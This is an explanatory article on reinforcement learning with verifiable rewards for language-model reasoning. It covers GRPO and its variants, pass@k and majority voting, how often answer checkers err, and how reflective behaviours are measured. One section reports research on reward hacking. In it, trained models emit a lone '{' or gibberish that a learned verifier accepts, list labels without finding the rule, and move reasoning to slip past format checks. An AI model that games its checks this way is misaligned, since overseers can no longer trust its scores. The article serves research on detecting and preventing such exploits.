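# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for language-model reasoning, and whether a model's own agreement and confidence can replace the verifier

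## Background: sampling, reward and the measures used

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule or program, called the verifier, determines whether a language model's output earns a reward, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a known one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* for a last stage of training that rewards a response only when it passes the check. In their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute large gains in mathematics and code to RLVR.

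Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires someone to supply the known answers or tests. Researchers have therefore asked whether signals from the model itself, such as agreement among several of its answers or its confidence in them, can replace the verifier.

### How a model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens, a factorization that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the starting point for all such training:

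$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. The model, seen as a distribution over responses, is called a policy, and a complete response sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same response each time. With random sampling, lowering the temperature setting favours the most probable tokens, and raising it makes the others more likely to be chosen.

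*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. The rest of this section uses an example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). A cyclist rides 60 miles, stopping once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM model, decoding greedily, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two chains sampled from the same model took the second stop into account and reached the correct answer, 25. The intermediate steps also give the model more computation, since it runs once for every token it writes.

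### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model is trained to predict the next token in a huge general corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of models, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion to let the model handle longer texts.

Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text mixed into the general data. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for post-training among the aims of mid-training. Mid-training matters for interpreting reinforcement-learning results because a model that has already seen many worked solutions is a different starting point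 for reinforcement learning than one that has not. The model produced by pretraining and mid-training is called the base model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token in example prompts and good responses. Preference tuning often comes next, using judgments of which of two responses is better, followed by RLVR. In the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, accuracy on MATH, a set of school competition problems, was 63.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after preference tuning and 67.3% after RLVR. Many reasoning experiments skip supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a set-up known as zero-RL.

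### The policy gradient

In supervised fine-tuning the model gets a response to imitate. In reinforcement learning it produces its own responses, and each receives a score. The update that turns scores into new weights is a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse that response scored than its comparison group. The update raises a response's log-probability when its advantage is positive and lowers it when its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

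Suppose the model writes ten rollouts for the cycling problem and four end in the correct answer, 25. Each correct rollout earns 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.4. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the correct rollouts an advantage of +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. The subtraction reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, computes advantages from a group of rollouts in much the same way.

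Two properties of the formula matter later. First, the same advantage usually applies to every token of a rollout, so a useless step in a response that happens to end correctly is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Second, the reward enters only as a number. No gradient passes through the verifier, so the verifier can be any program, and the update can be computed just as easily from a number unrelated to correctness.

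### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. For a vocabulary of four tokens, its maximum is log 4, or about 1.39 (with natural logarithms), reached when each token has probability 0.25. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17.

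Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and their order matters. If $U$ is the uniform distribution above and $P$ is the peaked one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| U)$ is about 1.22, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \| P)$ is about 2.08. The second is larger because it weights all four tokens equally, which gives more weight to the three that $P$ nearly rules out. Training code often uses a KL term to penalize the policy for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself. Self-certainty, one of the proposed replacements for the verifier, is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \| P)$ averaged over the tokens of a response.

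Neither quantity is a probability of being correct, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading either as one without further calibration. In the toy example, for example, the entropy is 0.17 whether the token with probability 0.97 is the correct digit or a wrong one.

### Counting correct answers: pass@1, pass@k and maj@k

Suppose the ten rollouts for the cycling problem give the final answers 25 (four times), 40 (three times), 45 (twice) and 15 (once).

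The pass@1 score is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, here 4 in 10. The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones and working out how often a random subset of size $k$ would miss all of them:

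$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n = 10$ and $c = 4$, this gives 0.67 for $k = 2$ and 0.98 for $k = 5$. For $k \ge 7$ it is 1, since only six answers are wrong. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.4)^k$, which Chen and colleagues show is biased, gives 0.64 for $k = 2$ and 0.92 for $k = 5$.

The maj@k score depends on the most frequent of $k$ answers. Here the correct answer, 25, is the most frequent of the ten, so the problem counts as solved under maj@10. If the wrong answers were instead 40 five times and 15 once, with 25 still appearing four times, every pass@k value would stay the same, but maj@10 would drop from 1 to 0. On a benchmark, each score is an average over all the problems.

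The gaps between these measures can be wide. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model on MATH. It solved 27.6% of problems with one greedy answer and 43.4% by majority vote over 256 samples, and its pass@256 was 84.5%. Majority voting on MATH reached 97% of its eventual accuracy by 64 samples, while pass@k kept rising as rare correct answers turned up.

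A model can pass a problem under pass@256 with one right answer among 256 samples, but picking out that answer takes a verifier, which a user with a new problem does not have. Majority voting only requires counting answers. With so many samples, some correct answers also come from bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems that the model failed by majority vote but passed because of a single correct sample, and estimated that about 30% of those samples had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. After discounting them, they put the true pass@256 above 68%. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, so comparing two reported scores requires checking it. For one of the code models of Chen and colleagues, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples make at least one success more likely.

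### Self-consistency, and when a vote helps

Majority voting entered this field as a decoding method that required no training, which Wang and colleagues named self-consistency. It samples several chains of thought for one question, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on a set of school word problems rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The intuition is that sound chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes vary and seldom produce the same number.

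Two of their side results bear on whether such signals could replace a verifier. The share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. Weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability of its response gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its responses, right or wrong. This second result comes from an untrained signal in a 2022 model, so it does not settle how useful confidence is in general, but it is a reason not to treat agreement and confidence as interchangeable.

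Voting can also lower accuracy, because it amplifies whichever answer the model already gives more often. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over five independent samples raises a per-sample accuracy of 60% to about 68%, but lowers one of 40% to about 32%. With 25 samples, the results are roughly 85% and 15%.

With more than two possible answers, the spread of the errors matters as much as the accuracy. A model might still be right 40% of the time, but with its errors split evenly among six wrong answers, at 10% each. The most common answer in five samples, with ties broken at random, is then right about 60% of the time, compared with 32% when there is only one wrong answer. Errors on open-ended numerical problems are often spread out like this, which is a large part of why voting does well on them. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions have fewer possible wrong answers,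 so errors on them are less spread out.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves how voting behaves as the number of samples grows. An answer's probability is the total probability of every chain of thought that ends in it. Let $\delta$ be the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up. The chance that a vote over $n$ samples misses the most probable answer shrinks exponentially in $n\delta^2$. With more samples, the vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

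### The recurring test beds

Six sets of problems come up again and again in this research:

- MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, which covers school competition mathematics from algebra to precalculus.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 hard problems per paper, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. A year's two papers make only 30 problems, so one problem is worth over three percentage points.
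- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions, are the easier contests through which students qualify for AIME.
- GSM8K consists of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, much like the cycling question.
- Countdown asks for an expression that reaches a target from given numbers, for instance 31 from 3, 7 and 8 (3 × 8 + 7). Several expressions may be right, so the verifier evaluates the expression and does not match it against a stored solution.
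- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems along with their release dates, which lets a tester keep only those published after a model's training data ends.

### When there is no reference answer

All six come with answers, tests or a rule for checking, and RLVR needs the same for every problem it trains on. Producing these takes work even when scoring is automatic. Yang and colleagues point out that each new task needs its own target, that experts are expensive where the problems are hard, and that open-ended tasks may have several valid answers rather than one to store.

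Without the reference answer to the cycling problem, a trainer has only the ten rollouts and the probabilities the model gave to their tokens. It could reward the rollouts that agree with the most common answer, or the ones with the highest self-certainty. On the first set of ten answers, majority voting would reward the four correct rollouts, just as a verifier would. On the second set, it would reward the five that incorrectly answered 40, and nothing in the training loop would detect the mistake. In practice, it matters how often each case occurs and how that balance changes once training starts to shift the votes.

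## Building the check and running the update

RLVR with trusted reference answers is the standard that any substitute for the verifier has to meet, but its verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. GRPO in its original form also adds distortions unrelated to correctness.

### From STaR to Tülu 3

Researchers were training models on their own correct answers before the name RLVR existed. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out reasoning for problems with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. They left failed attempts out of the training data. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there.

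Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a partial response will earn. This takes a lot of memory and compute when the policy is a large language model. DeepSeekMath (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt.

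Lambert and colleagues named the approach in November 2024 and extended it beyond mathematics. They gathered about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. A correct response received a reward of 10, an incorrect one received 0, and one that reached the length limit without finishing received a penalty of 10. They trained with PPO and a KL penalty. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room left to improve. Using the verifier's reward alone worked better than adding the score of a learned reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

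Two months later DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and much of the open work since has used GRPO or a variant of it. Olmo 3 keeps Tülu 3's order of stages, but its reinforcement-learning stage uses a modified GRPO and adds code and general chat, with a language model judging the chat responses.

### How a verifier checks an answer

For a mathematics problem, the verifier first has to find the answer in what may be several pages of reasoning. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a check for MATH in four steps:

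1. Extract the contents of the last `\boxed{}` command, which the model uses to mark its final answer. If there is none, look for a phrase such as "the final answer is".
2. Normalize the extracted answer and the reference by removing units and currency symbols and putting fractions and roots into a standard form. Accept if they match.
3. If both are numbers, accept if they agree to within one part in a million or so.
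4. Otherwise convert both to symbolic form, subtract one from the other and simplify. Accept if the result is zero.

Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5. The strings may differ after the second step, but the third step accepts the answer because the two numbers are equal. The fourth step handles pairs such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. The check does not fall back on the last number in the response, because a number from the working could match the reference by coincidence.

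Small choices in these steps can greatly affect which answers a verifier accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote thousands of reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used verifiers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. A string-based verifier descended from DeepSeekMath's code rejected 25.4% of the rewrites that converted between fractions and decimals. Two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Most of the library's failures came from whitespace and punctuation. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

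Xin also found that one verifier accepted wrong answers. It allowed any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was at least 10,000 (such as 10,001 for 10,000), and none when the reference was smaller. AIME answers stop at 999, so a test on AIME would never reveal this error. Models do not produce these rewrites at equal rates, so the percentages are not error rates in training, but they do show that an accuracy score depends partly on the verifier.

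For code, each unit test supplies an input and checks the program's output. A program that passes may still fail on an input that no test covers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the base-model samples that a longer list of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, because the added tests had faults too.

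A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a bad proof almost never passes. But the checker does not verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof can earn a reward for solving a different problem. One pipeline in the survey automatically translated each proposed answer into a formal statement and then tried to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

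Many recipes also reward the format of a response, since an answer that the verifier cannot find counts as wrong. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for a response with no box. The model can learn from these rewards even before it solves any problem. If eight rollouts are all wrong and four of them box their answers, the average reward is −0.75, and the boxed ones score above it. The update makes boxing more likely, but it also makes those four wrong solutions more likely.

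### How often verifiers are wrong

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects. Studies often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate.

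Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on a strong reasoning model's responses to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, recall was below 60%. Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses, because they solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

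Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected were correct. This much-quoted figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, so a fairly ordinary false-negative rate can produce it. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and the verifier rejects 15% of the correct answers, it rejects 12 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes.

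Verifiers that are language models tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a model-based one with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. One exception is a reward model in the same survey, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

A common compromise is to run the rules first and ask a model only about the responses that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this way. Its best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. The benefit depends on the type of problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most where answers were hard to check,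 and that either rules or a model sufficed for competition problems with numerical answers.

### Random errors and errors the model can exploit

Some arithmetic shows why training can survive a poor verifier. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the verifier's errors depend on nothing else. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\, c$$

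where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting the group average removes the first term, which leaves a signal in the right direction but weaker. For the two MATH-500 verifiers above, the factor in brackets is 0.90 for the rule-based one and 0.50 for the model-based one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the sign of this factor decides the outcome: the model learns when it is positive, drifts at zero and gets worse when it is negative.

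Experiments with random errors give broadly similar results, though some models tolerate more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

The calculation fails when the verifier's errors depend on something the model can control. In one controlled arithmetic experiment in the survey, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. This can happen even if the model never sees the verifier's code, because if the model occasionally produces the word by chance, each update makes the word more common.

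Huang and colleagues documented a verifier flaw that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned a small language model to judge answers, which made it a better verifier by the usual measures. On the responses that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-4o score samples from each checkpoint as an independent reference. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long run of gibberish, in place of an answer, and the verifier accepted it. Accuracy on the benchmarks then collapsed. A similar run used a different verifier, which gave a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and showed no such gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's scores.

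Rule-based checks are harder to fool, but models can still exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asked models to find a general rule explaining some labelled examples. The program checked only whether the output gave the right labels. Trained models learned to list each example's label without finding any rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Models find similar shortcuts around format rules. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe medical question-answering models that put a bare answer in the space reserved for reasoning or wrote their reasoning outside it. The paper proposes a penalty for each.

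Models do not exploit every leak in a check. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained on the leaky MBPP tests and found that the leak raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. The error rate before training does not show whether a model will exploit the leak, so a practitioner needs a second, trusted score alongside the training reward.

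### The GRPO objective, term by term

For each prompt $x$, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the current policy, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

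$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

- $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and all its tokens share it. Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the rollout. It starts at 1 and moves away as the trainer takes several update steps on the same batch.
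- The minimum and the clip limit how much one batch can change the policy. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct rollout stops gaining once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong rollout stops losing once its probability has fallen by 20%.
- $L_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$. Dividing by its length $|y_i|$ averages over its tokens, and dividing by $G$ averages over the group.
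- The last term is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model from the start of the run, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

Take a group of eight rollouts of which two are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in the denominator gets 0.463, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

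Now suppose all eight are correct. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The same happens when all eight are wrong.

The formula also shows why a rare false positive can do so much harm. If the model cannot solve a problem and the verifier wrongly accepts one of the eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, more than either correct rollout received in the first example.

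### Choosing problems the model sometimes solves

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight rollouts contains both correct and wrong answers with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is 99% for $p = 0.5$ and 90% for $p = 0.25$, but only 34% for $p = 0.05$ and 8% for $p = 0.01$. The figures for very easy problems are the same by symmetry. Generating rollouts for problems that are far too hard or too easy therefore uses compute but adds almost nothing to training.

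The simplest remedy is to sample several answers to each problem before training and keep the problems with a middling pass rate. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 harder problems. Llama-3.1-8B had solved each of them in at most 20% of attempts, and a stronger reasoning model had solved each in exactly one of four. Other groups use difficulty ratings that come with the data, such as the levels 1 to 5 in MATH.

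Filtering problems by pass rate is unreliable because the rates go out of date as the policy improves, and they may come from a different model. They also depend on the verifier. A problem whose reference answer is wrong, or whose correct answer the rules cannot recognize, has a low pass rate, just as a hard problem does, so a filter that favours low pass rates will tend to collect such problems.

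False negatives also waste groups during training. Early in the runs of Xu and colleagues, the rule-based verifier found no correct rollout for about 50% of prompts. That fell to 35% when they rechecked the rollouts with language models. So for roughly one prompt in seven, the model had produced a correct answer that contributed nothing to the update.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO from Yu and colleagues, filters prompts during training. Its dynamic sampling discards every group whose rollouts all have the same reward and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups, so the selection adjusts as the policy changes. This requires extra sampling, and the amount grows as the model learns to solve more of its training problems on every attempt. Dynamic sampling skips problems that the model never solves, so it does not help with them.

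### Length, standard deviation and the KL penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in the GRPO objective. One comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. If two wrong rollouts have the same advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token is weighted by −0.0058 in the short one and −0.00058 in the long one. The update therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, while favouring short responses among the correct ones. Many researchers had taken the growth of responses during training as a sign of deeper reasoning, but this bias offers another explanation for part of that growth.

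Dividing by the standard deviation causes the other bias. With eight rollouts per problem, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four are correct and 0.331 when one is. Dividing by the smaller number gives the problem with one correct rollout about one and a half times the weight of the other, purely because of its pass rate. Problems that the model nearly always solves get the same boost.

Their repair, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It instead divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum length, and uses the reward minus the average as the advantage. In the worked group, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from MATH. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on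 the test benchmarks were much shorter. Accuracy was about the same, so the main benefit is saved computation. They also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, even though the PPO formula does not contain it.

They also dropped the KL penalty. A learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty helps keep the policy from straying too far from that text. But they argue that a rule that compares answers stays equally accurate however much the policy changes. Dropping the penalty also means they don't have to keep a reference model in memory.

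The argument holds for a verifier that is equally accurate everywhere, but the falling recall on stronger models' answers and the single-character exploit show that some verifiers are not. The KL penalty also protects abilities that the reward does not measure. When Lambert and colleagues weakened it, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all their tests usually fell. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the penalty can limit final accuracy when the verifier is noisy, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty's pull on the policy. Dropping the penalty seems reasonable for a narrow mathematics run with a well-tested checker, but riskier for a general model or a model-based verifier. Olmo 3 dropped both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and it filters out groups with uniform rewards.

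### Learning from wrong rollouts alone

In the worked group, six of the eight rollouts were wrong, and half of the total push came from them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much each half contributes by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH's 7,500 training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. In some runs they updated only on correct rollouts, which is close to what STaR did. In others they updated only on wrong ones, so the model was never rewarded for a right answer.

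Training on wrong rollouts alone improved pass@k over the base model at nearly every $k$ up to 256 and often matched PPO and GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, it reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on the MATH test set, against 93.9% for GRPO. Training on correct rollouts alone did not improve Qwen3-4B. It raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but for $k$ above 8 the trained model's pass@k fell below that of the base model.

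The explanation is that penalising a wrong answer moves probability to the alternatives that the model already rated as likely, and favours the likelier ones. Suppose the model gives the token "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.2. It samples "6", and the answer is wrong. In the loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the score of the sampled token, before conversion into a probability, falls in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their own probabilities, by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "7" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "2". If "6" had been correct, its score would rise and the scores of "7" and "2" would fall, even if one of them also led to a correct solution.

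The same formula limits the damage a penalty can do. A token with probability 0.99 has a factor of only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so penalizing a wrong solution barely changes the probabilities of the routine words and arithmetic the model was nearly certain about.

This kind of training can only redistribute probability among outputs the model could already produce, and both models were already strong at mathematics. A weaker model might have no good alternatives to shift probability towards. Zhu and colleagues proposed keeping both correct and wrong rollouts but giving the correct ones less weight, which improved pass@k on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. However, giving more weight to wrong rollouts makes the verifier's rejections more important, and the most common mistake of rule-based checkers is rejecting correct answers.

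## Checking whether training brought out verification, backtracking and subgoals

A verifier scores only the final answer, so rising accuracy does not show how the reasoning changed. Reports on zero-RL often point to responses in which the model writes "wait", goes back and corrects itself. These reports can conflate three claims: that words like "wait" became more common, that the model checks and revises its work more often, and that this checking is why it solves more problems. The first is easy to test by counting words, but the third requires an experiment that changes how much the model checks, and few studies have run one.

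### Four behaviours in one puzzle

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four behaviours that make a response look more like a search than a straight run of steps:

- Verification compares a result with what the problem requires.
- Backtracking explicitly drops an approach that has failed and tries another.
- Subgoal setting names an intermediate result to reach on the way to the answer.
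- Backward chaining works from the desired result back towards the starting information.

One of their Countdown puzzles asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Each line of this invented response shows one of the behaviours:

| Line of the response | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, which is not 32, and the 25 is still unused. | Verification |
| Adding and subtracting will not get there. Start again with a multiplication. | Backtracking |
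| 32 is 8 × 4, so multiplying by 4 at the end would need an 8. | Backward chaining |
| First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Subgoal setting |

The response can then finish with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. A model could easily write the last two lines as one sentence, so the counts for backward chaining and subgoal setting depend partly on how the counter divides the text. Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviors because they are easy to spot, and mention others worth studying, such as drawing analogies.

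### Keywords, judge models and planted errors

The simplest way to measure reflection is to count keywords. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, after asking three experts for words that signal reflection. The paper's supplement lists the final ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count is easy to repeat, but "but" and "however" also appear in many sentences that reconsider nothing. Longer responses also tend to contain more of these words, so a fair comparison divides the count by the number of tokens.

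Keyword counts miss checks that the model does not put into words. Late in one of Gandhi and colleagues' runs, the model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until it reached the target. A keyword count would fall here even though the model was still searching.

Sampling settings also affect how often a model writes "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. A version of Olmo 3 trained with zero-RL wrote it about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. Published rates are therefore comparable only if the prompts, temperatures and length limits match.

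A second method is to have another language model count the behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each response with examples of a behaviour, asked how many times that behaviour occurred, and repeated this for all four behaviours. A judge model can recognize a check that contains no keyword, but it also makes mistakes, and it may make more of them on responses from early checkpoints than on those from late ones.

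Kou and colleagues found a case where the choice of judge reversed the result. They took 60 sentences from Olmo 3 before and after zero-RL, and a panel of experts agreed on which ones revised an earlier step. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By the labels of one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge mistook many ordinary sentences from the base model for revisions. By a second judge's labels, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the experts' result. The first judge's overall agreement with the experts looked respectable, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so an agreement score alone would not have exposed the problem. The sample is small, but it shows that an unchecked judge can get the direction of a trend wrong. Anyone using a judge should compare it with human labels from both before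 and after training.

The third method plants an error and watches what happens. Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a solution, all correct, and made a copy with one arithmetic mistake. The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a word of revision appeared within two sentences. The hit rate (HR) is the share of faulty openings after which the word appears, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of correct ones. Two quantities from signal detection theory summarize them:

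$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\big]$$

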